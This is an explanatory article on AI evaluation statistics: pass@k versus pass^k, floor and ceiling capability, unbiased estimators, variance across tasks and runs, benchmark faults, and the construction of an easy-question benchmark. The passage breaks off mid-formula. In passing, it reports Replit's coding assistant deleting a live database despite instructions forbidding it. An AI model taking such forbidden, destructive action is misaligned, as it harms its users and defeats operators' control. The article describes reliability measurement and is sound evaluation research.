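# Measuring AI reliability and peak capability: how to tell whether a model's floor or its ceiling has risen

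## Floor, ceiling and average: three things a score can mean

Developers test an AI system by giving it a set of tasks, and they usually report its average score. That average depends on both the system's ceiling, which is the most difficult work it can do at least some of the time, and its floor, which is the work it does correctly every time. A new model can get a higher average because it does things no earlier model could do, or because it consistently succeeds at tasks earlier models sometimes failed. A mathematician looking for one correct proof among a hundred attempts cares mostly about the ceiling, while an airline that wants software to handle refunds cares mostly about the floor.

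### Tasks, runs and agents

A task is a single problem with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded, and a benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks. A run is one attempt by a system at one task, with nothing carried over from earlier attempts. Papers also call a run a trial, rollout or sample. The success rate is the share of runs that succeed, on one task or over a set of them. Most headline scores are pass@1, the average success rate over a benchmark with one run per task.

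A software test, a comparison with a stored answer, a human marker or another AI model may decide whether an attempt succeeded. When the task involves acting, the judgement should depend on the result and ignore the system's own account of it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

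An agent here is a language model that works in a loop. It picks an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, receives the result, and picks again. The software that supplies the tools and runs the loop is called the scaffold. An agent's score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic points out, and a better scaffold can raise the floor or the ceiling without any change to the model.

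### Why the same task gives different results

Ask a model the same thing twice and the two answers will often differ. Part of this is deliberate. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

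Here $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a toy customer-support agent with four possible next moves: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question or deny the request. With raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. So the agent usually looks up the order, but in about one run out of fifty it denies the request straight away. Halving the temperature raises the probability of looking up the order to 87% and lowers the probability of denial to 0.1%.

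Such a draw may change only the wording of a chatbot's answer, but it can change everything an agent does afterward. If the draw selects the clarifying question, the scaffold sends it, and the customer's reply becomes part of the text that the model reads before its next move. The model then has different information than it would in a run that began with the order record, and the two runs may end in different refund decisions. Runs can also differ because databases and web pages change or services time out. In benchmarks where a second language model plays the customer, the customer's wording varies between runs too.

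An operator can set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the top-scoring token, but some randomness remains because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Other users' traffic therefore changes the last digits of the scores, which can change the token chosen when two are nearly tied.

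*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows how much a model's answers to the same request can vary even at temperature zero. The company sent an openly available model one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in Queens and 8 in New York City, and the answers diverged further from there. After the engineers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched, though the model ran more slowly.

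Changing the batch size does not always change the answer. In a small demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt gave a different answer in a batch of 8 but its original answer in batches of 32 and 128. Hardware also affects results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared accuracy across 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, and found that the variation almost vanished when the computation kept more digits. But rounding is a poor explanation for one model outscoring another, because *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found numerical variation of similar size in different models. That variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant only for those between about 0.2 and 0.8.

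*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that for agents variability is "a signal, not noise", since an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score is high. Treating this variability as noise around a true score and averaging it away can hide those failures.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents attempt a benchmark of 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 70 tasks and always fails the other 30. Agent B has a 70% chance of solving each task. Both have an expected pass@1 of 70%, so the score from a single run can't show which agent is which. The difference appears on a second run, when Agent A fails the same 30 tasks again. If Agent B failed 30 tasks the first time, it will now solve about 21 of those and fail about 21 of the 70 it solved before.

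If each agent gets five runs per task, we can score the results in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs on a task succeeds, averaged over tasks, and it measures the ceiling. Pass^k (spoken "pass hat k") is the chance that all $k$ runs succeed, averaged the same way, and it measures the floor. For A both are 70%, because repeating a task never changes its result. For B the chance of five failures in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so pass@5 is 99.8%, while pass^5 is 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. The reliability gap is pass@k minus pass^k, which is zero for A and 83 percentage points for B.

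| Agent | Average (pass@1) | At least once in five (pass@5) | Every time in five (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always solves 70 tasks, never the other 30 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B: solves each task 70% of the time | 70% | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| B after an upgrade to 95% on each task | 95% | over 99.9% | 77.4% |
| A after an upgrade to 20% on the other 30 | 76% | 90.2% | 70.0% |

Suppose B's developers raise its success rate to 95% on every task. "At least once" barely rises because it was already near 100%, while "every time" climbs from 16.8% to 77.4%. This is a floor gain without a ceiling gain, because B now does reliably what it could already do. The last row of the table shows the opposite case. A still solves its 70 tasks every time, and now has a 20% chance of solving each of the other 30 on any given run. Its ceiling rises by about 20 points and its floor stays the same. The averages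 rise by 25 points for B and 6 for A, but they don't show whether the floor or the ceiling has risen.

Whether A or B is better depends on the buyer. A's user can learn which 70 tasks it handles and then hand those over without checking the results. Everything B produces has to be checked, but if checking is easy, B will get through nearly the whole list in a few tries.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that two agents can have equal accuracy even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails at random. They measure consistency by computing $(2p-1)^2$ for each task, where $p$ is the success rate on that task, and averaging over tasks. On this measure, A scores 1 and B scores 0.16. An agent that failed all 100 tasks every time would also score 1, so consistency alone does not measure an agent's floor.

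Milder versions of A and B appear in real data. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two sets of questions on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. One set is about small tables of data, and the other is about whether a logical argument is valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent from run to run but varied more from question to question, like agent A. Their results on the logic questions were closer to B's.

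Switching off the randomness would not make B behave like A in practice. At temperature zero, on a server with no rounding differences, B would give one fixed answer per task, so its measured reliability gap would be zero. But a slightly different wording of the same request could still turn a success into a failure, or the reverse.

### Three meanings of "floor"

The pass^k metric measures whether an agent succeeds repeatedly on the same task. It doesn't measure how hard the task is, so the 70 tasks that Agent A completes dependably might be the hardest 70 on the list.

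Other writers use "floor" to mean performance on the easiest tasks, the ones nobody expects a capable system to get wrong. They usually judge what is easy by human standards, because models solve some very hard problems and still fail elementary ones. *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), includes questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. People typically needed about a minute per question.

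Their main measure of the floor combines easy questions with repeated runs. It groups the questions into families of four close variants and calculates the chance that a model gets every variant right on all four runs, 16 runs in all. A low score on this demanding measure can have two quite different causes. A model that always solves three variants and never the fourth gets zero for that family. A model with a 96% success rate on each of the four gets about 52%, since 0.96¹⁶ is 0.52. Readers need the success rate on each question to tell the first model's blind spot from the second's occasional lapses.

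"Floor" can also refer to the worst thing that happens when a run fails. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In a table of successes and failures, that run counts the same as one that ended in a badly formatted answer. Borrowing from safety engineering, they score this kind of harm separately, as one minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of the breach. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes the worst category of harm in the other 1% still scores 0.99, which looks excellent, so they keep the safety score out of their overall reliability average and treat any deterioration in it as a hard constraint.

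*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents, handles severity differently. A run scores zero if the agent takes an action that the task's rules forbid, however well it does the rest. The benchmark defines its "reliability floor" as the share of tasks that an agent passes on every run, so one forbidden action in three runs is enough to exclude a task from that share. The floor therefore reflects misconduct, but it doesn't distinguish harmful actions from ordinary failures.

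### Two meanings of "ceiling"

The most literal ceiling is the hardest task that any model has ever solved, even if it succeeded only once after many failed attempts. The other common meaning is narrower. It is the share of a fixed set of tasks that one model can solve given many tries, which is pass@k. Epoch AI, a research group, measured both in October 2025 for FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once across all models, while the share solved by GPT-5 alone appeared to level off below 50% over 32 runs.

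With pass@k, whether a problem lies above or below a model's ceiling depends partly on $k$, the number of tries. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three programming problems on which their model's success rates were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. In five tries, the model would solve the middle one about 61% of the time. It would probably fail the last one in five tries, but in a hundred it would have about a 39% chance of solving it at least once.

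A ceiling of this kind is also useful only if someone can pick out the successful run. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best of the $k$ attempts. Programmers can often run the tests themselves, but a high pass@100 may be of little use to a person who wants one good legal argument out of a hundred and has no such oracle.

The difficulty of the tasks matters just as much. Kelly and colleagues use the phrase "capability ceiling" for success in at least one of four runs on their elementary questions. A model that scores near 100% can handle simple tasks such as counting mugs, but we can't infer from this how hard a problem it could solve. A task that no run solves may be too hard for the model, or it may be faulty. Anthropic advises that with leading models, zero successes in a hundred runs usually indicates a broken task.

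### Where the two measures came from

Pass@k began as the "success rate at B" in *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which described a Stanford system that turned line-by-line descriptions into working programs. The system could try many candidate programs, so the paper reported the share of problems for which it found an acceptable one within B trials. Two years later, Chen and colleagues used the measure under the name pass@k, crediting Kulal's group, to evaluate Codex, OpenAI's early programming model. Their main finding was that repeated sampling works surprisingly well. Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, where a successful second attempt doesn't help a customer whose first attempt failed. It kept pass@k for discovering solutions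 and proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for work that demands consistency. By 2026, Ye and colleagues were reporting the average, pass@k and pass^k side by side.

An evaluator first has to work out how to estimate a system's floor and ceiling from a limited number of runs, and then whether the system gets easy questions right every time, whether agents repeat their successes, and how small error rates add up over long tasks. They then have to determine whether a new model raised its floor, its ceiling or both, and how much weight a suite of benchmarks gives to each. Finally, they have to decide which of the two should count when judging risk or how fast AI is advancing.

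## How to calculate success in at least one run and in every run

In the comparison of agents A and B, the success rates were given, but an evaluator testing a real agent has only a record of passes and failures and must estimate pass@k and pass^k from it.

### The two formulas

The evaluator runs the agent $n$ times on each task, starting from a clean environment each time, and counts the successes, $c$. The choice of $k$, the number of attempts the metric covers, should reflect how people will use the system. If a programmer will generate five patches and run the tests on each, pass@5 fits, because it estimates the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. If a support agent handles the same kind of return eight times a day and the shop wants no mistakes, pass^8 is closer, because it estimates the chance that all eight succeed. The formulas need at least $k$ runs per task, and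 extra runs make the estimates more precise.

If an agent succeeds in three of five runs on a task and $k = 2$, the runs form ten different pairs. Three pairs contain two successes, six contain one success and one failure, and one contains two failures. Both runs succeed in three of the ten pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 30%. At least one run succeeds in nine of the ten, so the estimate of pass@2 is 90%.

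The general formulas do the same count for any $k$. The binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ runs out of $n$, and it is zero when there are fewer than $k$ runs to pick from. With $M$ tasks and $c_i$ successes on task $i$:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right] \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

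Yao and colleagues gave both formulas in this form, taking the first from the Codex paper. Both are unbiased: if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times, the estimates would average out to the true value. Any $k$ of the runs are independent attempts at the task, so if the true success rate on the task is $p$, they all succeed with probability $p^k$, and at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Averaging over every possible set of $k$ runs leaves those expected values unchanged, even though the sets overlap. The overlap only limits how much the averaging can reduce the noise.

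### A shortcut that overstates the floor

A common shortcut is to raise the observed success rate to the power $k$, giving $(c/n)^k$. Philipp Schmid's *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) defines pass^k this way, and El Filali and Bedar follow it. For three successes in five runs and $k = 2$, the shortcut gives 36%, whereas counting pairs gave 30%. The shortcut is equivalent to drawing runs with replacement, so the same successful run can count twice.

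Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that the shortcut is biased upward whenever $k$ is above 1 and the true success rate is neither 0 nor 1. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, so its true pass^2 is 25%, and the evaluator makes two runs. The shortcut gives 100% when both runs succeed (a quarter of the time), 25% when only one does (half the time), and 0 when neither does (a quarter of the time), so it averages 37.5%. The unbiased formula gives 100% when both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, so it averages 25%.

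*Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4* (2025) explains that the matching shortcut for pass@k, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, underestimates the true value on average. In the two-run example, it averages 62.5% when the true value is 75%. An evaluator who used both shortcuts in that example would on average report a reliability gap of 25 points for an agent whose true gap is 50. The bias shrinks when $n$ is much larger than $k$, but evaluators often can't afford that many runs of an agent.

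### Why one task's estimate means little

With 8 successes in 10 runs and $k = 8$, the shortcut gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. The unbiased formula gives 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contains only successes. If the agent's true success rate on this task is 80%, its true pass^8 is 16.8%, so the shortcut happens to be exactly right even though it is over seven times the unbiased estimate. The table shows what an evaluator would see over many repetitions of the same ten-run test.

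| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| Average over all outcomes | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The unbiased formula is right on average, but a single estimate is usually far off. Only the outcome with nine successes, which happens about a quarter of the time, gives a figure near the true 16.8%. Milletarì and Kundu derive its exact variance for one task by asking how many runs two randomly chosen sets of $k$ have in common:

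$$\operatorname{Var} = \sum_{j=0}^{k} w_j\,p^{2k-j} \;-\; p^{2k}, \qquad w_j = \binom{k}{j}\binom{n-k}{k-j}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Here $w_j$ is the chance that the two sets share exactly $j$ runs. In this example the standard deviation is 30 percentage points, nearly twice the quantity being estimated. Averaging over 100 such tasks reduces it to 3 points. The main argument for the unbiased formula is that adding tasks does not reduce the shortcut's 12-point overestimate.

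Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) report the 2.2% figure in *AgentWorld*, a system for testing agents on simulated users, and interpret it as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. Ten runs of one task are too few to support that interpretation, since one more success would have raised the figure to 20%.

### Why a 70% average doesn't mean 34% over three runs

Schmid calculates that a flight-rebooking agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 34.3% chance of handling three requests without a failure. El Filali and Bedar repeat the calculation, and Anthropic gives a similar one in which a 75% success rate becomes a 42% chance of three successes. This method is correct for repeated runs of one task with a known success rate. It gives the right pass^3 from a benchmark's average only if the agent has the same success rate on every task. Agents A and B both averaged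 70%, but A's pass^3 is 70% and B's is 34.3%.

When success rates differ between tasks, raising the average to the power $k$ always understates pass^k. For $k = 2$, the error equals the variance of the success rates across tasks, so pass^2 is the square of the average success rate plus that variance. For agent A, this gives 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. Measurements on real agents show that the error can become very large at higher $k$.

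In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests to check the fixes. The table shows two of their results alongside Yao and colleagues' result for GPT-4o on simulated retail customer service.

| Agent | Average (pass@1) | $k$ | Average raised to the power $k$ | Measured pass^k |
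|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retail service | 61% | 8 | 1.9% | about 25% |
| DeepSWE-preview, coding | 34.4% | 5 | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Devstral 2, coding | 63.5% | 5 | 10.3% | 49.1% |

All three agents are much more like A than the power formula implies. They nearly always solve many tasks and nearly always fail many others. The same mistake inflates the estimated ceiling. From Devstral 2's average, the formula predicts a pass@5 of 99.4%, but the measured figure is 76.2%.

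If three customers arrive with three different requests, picked at random from the benchmark, the chance that all three succeed is the average success rate cubed, which is 34.3% for both A and B. Schmid's example of consecutive rebooking requests may well describe this situation. Pass^k instead measures the chance that the same request succeeds all three times it is made. A company with a long queue of varied customers therefore needs the cubed average, while a customer who files the same claim every month needs pass^k.

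### Where the uncertainty comes from

A benchmark score based on one run per task will probably change when the benchmark is run again. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, software and temperature, and found that the highest and lowest of ten single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Devstral 2 at temperature zero scored between 60.6% and 66.6%. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported gain of two or three points may be noise. They recommend running each task several times, with a power analysis beforehand to find how many runs are needed to detect a gain of a given size.

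Run-to-run noise is only part of the uncertainty. The other part comes from the choice of tasks, because a different hundred tasks would have produced a different average. Milletarì and Kundu, who work at Microsoft, build their framework around this distinction. In their model, each task has its own true success rate, which is fixed but unknown, and the benchmark's tasks are a random sample from a larger population. Tasks belong in turn to scenarios, such as banking or retail, and the same reasoning applies again at that level. For an average over $M$ tasks with $n$ runs each, the variance is

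$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{Mn}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ is the average noise of a single run. More runs shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both.

A simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each shows the danger of ignoring variation between tasks. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 43% to 53%. Grouping the runs by task gave a standard error of 7.3 points and an interval of 34% to 63%. Adding runs kept narrowing the first interval, even though there were still only 20 tasks.

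The wider interval is right for a claim about work in general. Someone who cares only about the benchmark can drop the first term, because the tasks are then fixed, and can estimate the score as precisely as they like by adding runs. The statistical model also assumes that the tasks are roughly a random sample. Benchmark designers usually pick tasks by hand, and adding runs won't correct an unrepresentative selection.

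The same approach works for pass@k and pass^k, with $1-(1-p)^k$ or $p^k$ in place of $p$. The task-clustered bootstrap is simpler and needs no formula. A computer draws a new set of tasks at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, keeps all the runs of each task together, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. The LessWrong analysis *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* used this method on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench and found that the top two agents were statistically tied.

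Standard confidence intervals can be badly wrong near 0% and 100%, where measurements of the floor often fall. If an agent passes every run on a task, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty about the agent's success rate. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, works better. Agarwal and colleagues use it for a result of 3 successes in 8 runs and get a range of 14% to 69%. For 8 successes in 8 runs, the range is 68% to 100%.

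*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2026) replaces pass@k with a Bayesian estimate. The evaluator starts with a probability distribution over possible success rates and updates it with the results. If every rate is equally likely at the start, ten successes in ten runs give an expected pass^8 of 58%, compared with 100% from the unbiased formula. This estimate is much more sensible for a single task, but with few runs it depends strongly on the starting distribution.

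A confidence interval can be misleading even when the estimate and its variance are unbiased. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) found, in a study of human-rated systems, that 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. The study didn't examine pass^k, but pass^k estimates from small samples are at least as skewed as those it did examine, so there is little reason to expect their intervals to contain the true value more often.

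### More tasks or more runs

Suppose an evaluator can pay for 400 runs and wants to learn about the wider population of tasks. The next table applies the variance formulas above to four ways of allocating those runs, assuming that the agent's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

| Tasks × runs per task | Standard error of the average | Standard error of pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 2.5 points | no estimate possible |
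| 80 × 5 | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
| 40 × 10 | 5.0 points | 4.8 points |
| 20 × 20 | 6.8 points | 6.1 points |

To estimate the average success rate, it is best to run as many tasks as possible once each. Pass^5 needs at least five runs per task, and on these assumptions it is best to do exactly five and spend the rest of the budget on more tasks. But if writing a sound task costs far more than running it, adding runs is cheaper than adding tasks. An evaluator who wants to know which tasks an agent occasionally fails also needs many runs on each, because five successful runs can't distinguish a 90% success rate from a 100% one.

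That last limit matters when someone wants pass^k for a $k$ larger than the number of runs. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in 100 consecutive runs about once in 38,000 attempts, while an agent with a 100% success rate would always do so. An evaluator can barely tell these two agents apart from five runs per task, so any pass^100 calculated from those runs depends on an assumption about how success rates are distributed.

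Milletarì and Kundu tried their framework on Thinkingbox, a benchmark with five business scenarios of about 100 tasks each, using up to 40 runs per task. They compared the open model Qwen-3.8-27B with a version trained further with reinforcement learning. The average success rate rose in every scenario, by between 3.9 points (retail) and 14.5 points (banking support). Pass^k also rose, but the 95% intervals for the differences in pass@5 and pass@20 included zero. They take this to mean that the training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve. The data fit that reading, though an interval that includes zero doesn't rule out a small gain in the ceiling.

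Their task-level results show that an average can hide changes in opposite directions. In banking support, the success rate rose on 69 of the 104 tasks and fell on 28. On 46 tasks, the change was larger than their estimate of the noise. Chance alone would produce about five such changes in 104 comparisons, so most of the 46 are probably real, but the result for any single task is weak evidence.

### How many clean runs it takes to show high reliability

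An agent that has never failed in testing may still fail in use, and the number of clean runs sets a limit on how often. If the agent fails with probability $q$ on each run, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-q)^n$. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence can rule out every $q$ for which that chance is below 5%. Solving $(1-q)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

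By what statisticians call the rule of three, 100 clean runs show that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 clean runs, or about 4,700 runs if one of them fails. A good agent can easily miss this target, because one that fails only once in 10,000 runs still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000.

These runs have to be a representative sample of the work the agent will do. Suppose an agent always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 1% of its work, and the evaluator runs 30 randomly chosen tasks 100 times each. The chance that none of the 30 tasks is of that kind is 74%. All 3,000 runs could then succeed, and the evaluator would report 99.9% reliability for an agent that fails 1% of requests. If each run used a different randomly chosen task, the problem would almost certainly show up.

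Most published agent benchmarks are far too small to establish a very low failure rate. Yao and colleagues' retail set has 115 tasks and their airline set has 50. If an agent passed every retail task once, the result would support a failure rate below roughly 2.6%, and only for requests like those in the benchmark.

### What a faulty task does to the scores

A task that no agent can pass counts as zero in both pass@k and pass^k. If 5 tasks in 100 are impossible, neither score can rise above 95%. An inconsistent agent also looks slightly more consistent than it is, because those tasks add nothing to its reliability gap. For agent B with $k = 3$, the gap would be about 60 points, compared with 63 if every task were sound. Random faults are worse, because they look exactly like unreliability in the agent. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct work, perhaps because a test sometimes times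 out, an agent that never makes a mistake would get a pass@8 of almost 100% and a pass^8 of 66%.

Vague instructions can have the same effect. Anthropic describes a kind of fault found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, in which the task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for it in one particular place. An agent that guesses the location will sometimes pass. With a wrong answer key, by contrast, every correct answer fails, and a model passes if it makes the same error as the person who wrote the key. A claim of 99.9% reliability allows only one failure per thousand tasks, so one wrong key in a thousand uses up the whole allowance.

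Faults can also raise the floor. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their grader, which compares the final database with the correct one, would pass an agent that processed a return without asking the customer for the confirmation that the shop's policy requires. El Filali and Bedar point out that if a run has access to files left by an earlier one, the agent may benefit from work it has already done. A full disk may instead make a series of runs fail together. In both cases the runs are not independent, so the formulas for pass@k and pass^k do not apply.

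The usual safeguard is a reference solution, a known correct result that the grader has to accept. When building the retail tasks, Yao and colleagues also ran GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each task and inspected every one with a zero or low success rate. This catches faults that make a task too hard but not those that make it too easy, so an evaluator interested in the floor should also read some successful runs.

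### Measuring agreement between runs

Pass^k treats repeated runs of an identical request. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, extend the idea to requests that differ in form and should have the same outcome. Their measure is a U-statistic, the general name for an average over all subsets of a given size. The formulas for pass@k and pass^k belong to the same family. Raj and colleagues take every pair of runs and score how similar the two results are:

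$$U = \binom{n+1}{2}^{-1}\sum_{0 \le i < j \le n} s(y_i, y_j)$$

Here $y_0$ is the result for the original request, $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the results for the altered versions, and $s$ is the similarity between two results, from 0 to 1. In the experiments, $s$ is 1 if both runs pass or both fail, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score. It also gets a perfect score on the Princeton group's consistency formula, which is a rescaled version of the same quantity when the requests are identical.

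The experiments covered two agents, GPT-5-mini in OpenAI's Codex software and Kimi-K2 in the open-source OpenHands, on SWE-bench Verified, 64 data-transformation tasks and 500 function-calling tasks. Each agent ran each version of a request three times. Some versions changed only the wording, by paraphrasing the request, translating it into another language and back, or inserting irrelevant text. Others changed the environment, for instance by putting a bug's description in an issue tracker, where the agent had to look it up.

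Agreement mostly stayed between 0.75 and 0.90 when only the wording changed, but fell when the environment changed. With the issue tracker, Kimi-K2's success rate on the software tasks was 25% and its agreement was 0.61. It still used its tools in nearly the same proportions, but in a different order. When the function-calling tasks required XML instead of the more common JSON, its success rate dropped to 0.1% because it kept producing XML with mismatched tags. A benchmark that used only JSON would not have revealed this problem.

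The experimental results are more convincing than the accompanying statistical test. The test checks whether an agent is perfectly consistent, which a single disagreement between two runs disproves, so a "statistically significant" inconsistency adds little to the score itself. The theory also assumes that all tasks in a benchmark have the same expected consistency, which is hard to reconcile with the large differences between tasks that Milletarì and Kundu, among others, report. Finally, a paraphrase can change what a request means. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on careful design to prevent this and have no good way to verify that it does.

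### Common mistakes in counting

Several errors come from losing track of what counts as a run:

- If the software retries a failed attempt until it succeeds and logs the result as one run, the reported pass^k is partly a pass@k. The retries belong in the score only if the product will make them too.
- Leaving out runs that crashed raises the floor. A crash in the testing equipment justifies a repeat, but a crash that the agent caused is a failure.
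- When some tasks have more runs than others, an average over all runs gives those tasks extra weight. The Terminal-Bench analysis avoided this by giving each task the same weight.
- Two pass^k figures are comparable only at the same $k$, since a pass^3 will almost always look better than a pass^8 for the same agent.

A more basic mistake is to count unit tests as runs. A unit test checks one small part of a program, and a single attempt at a coding task may face dozens of them. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show the effect of entering the number of tests as $n$ and the number passed as $c$. An attempt that passes 4 of 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, even though both attempts failed. In their simulated benchmark, the error raised scores by 0.85 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. They describe it as current practice but demonstrate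 it only in their own implementation, so it is unclear how common it is elsewhere.

Their proposed replacement, "reliability@k", counts runs correctly, but it is still the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs, so it measures the ceiling despite its name.

They also had a coding agent attempt five real tasks from SWE-bench Verified, once each. On average its work passed 80% of the hidden tests, but it solved only one of the five tasks. On one of the others it passed 644 of 646 tests, and the two it failed were the ones that checked whether it had fixed the bug.

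## Testing whether easy questions are answered correctly every time

A few errors in the answer key can outnumber a good model's real mistakes, so anyone measuring the floor on easy questions has to check the questions as carefully as the models' answers. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) did this by cleaning up existing easy benchmarks. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) changed the names and numbers in familiar math questions to test whether a model had memorized their wording and couldn't solve others like them.

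Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind published on November 24, 2026, combines verified answers, altered questions and repeated runs. Kelly and colleagues know of no earlier benchmark that used both repeated runs and altered versions of elementary questions with text and images.

### How Google DeepMind chose the questions

The team began with elementary mistakes by new models that people had shared on social media. It expanded these into a pilot set of 500 questions, drawing also on public lists of failures and elementary-level reasoning exams. Many of the pilot questions needed several skills, so a wrong answer didn't show which skill was missing. The team therefore sorted the skills into 23 narrow categories, such as counting objects, reversing a string of letters or telling where an arrow points, and wrote new questions that each needed only one skill.

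Reviewers kept a new question, or seed, only if it was easy to explain, people could solve it without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it would look absurd. The team also gave each seed four times to a panel of five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They kept only the seeds that at least one model got wrong at least once, which left 321.

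The team then tried to write four variants of every seed. A variant might rename the people, reorder the clauses or change the layout of a picture, and its correct answer could differ from the seed's, but it had to require the same skill and be equally difficult. At least one of the seven models now on the panel also had to get each variant wrong. The team managed this for 315 seeds, which made 1,575 questions including the seeds.

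Four people attempted each seed, and the team dropped the 64 families whose seeds fewer than three people got right. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251 families because of ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong answer keys, grading problems or variants that had changed the task. Many families failed the audit even though most people had solved their seeds, which shows how hard it is to write easy questions with sound answers.

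Finally, the team cut one variant from each family. If the audit had flagged a variant, they removed it. Otherwise they removed a redundant variant that models had passed most often, which made the exam slightly harder. The finished benchmark has 544 questions, in 136 families of four, and covers 20 of the original 23 categories. Google DeepMind has published 112 of the questions and keeps the other 432 private so that developers can't train models on them.

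### Scoring a family

One of the published questions comes with a picture of a neon sign, and the model has to list the color of the third letter of each word in order. The correct answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The other three questions in the family are also about colors and use the same logic. Each model answers every question six times without tools, and another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compares the answers with the key.

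Kelly and colleagues first estimate pass@4 and pass^4 for each question from its six runs, using the unbiased formulas. They then combine the four questions $j$ of a family $f$:

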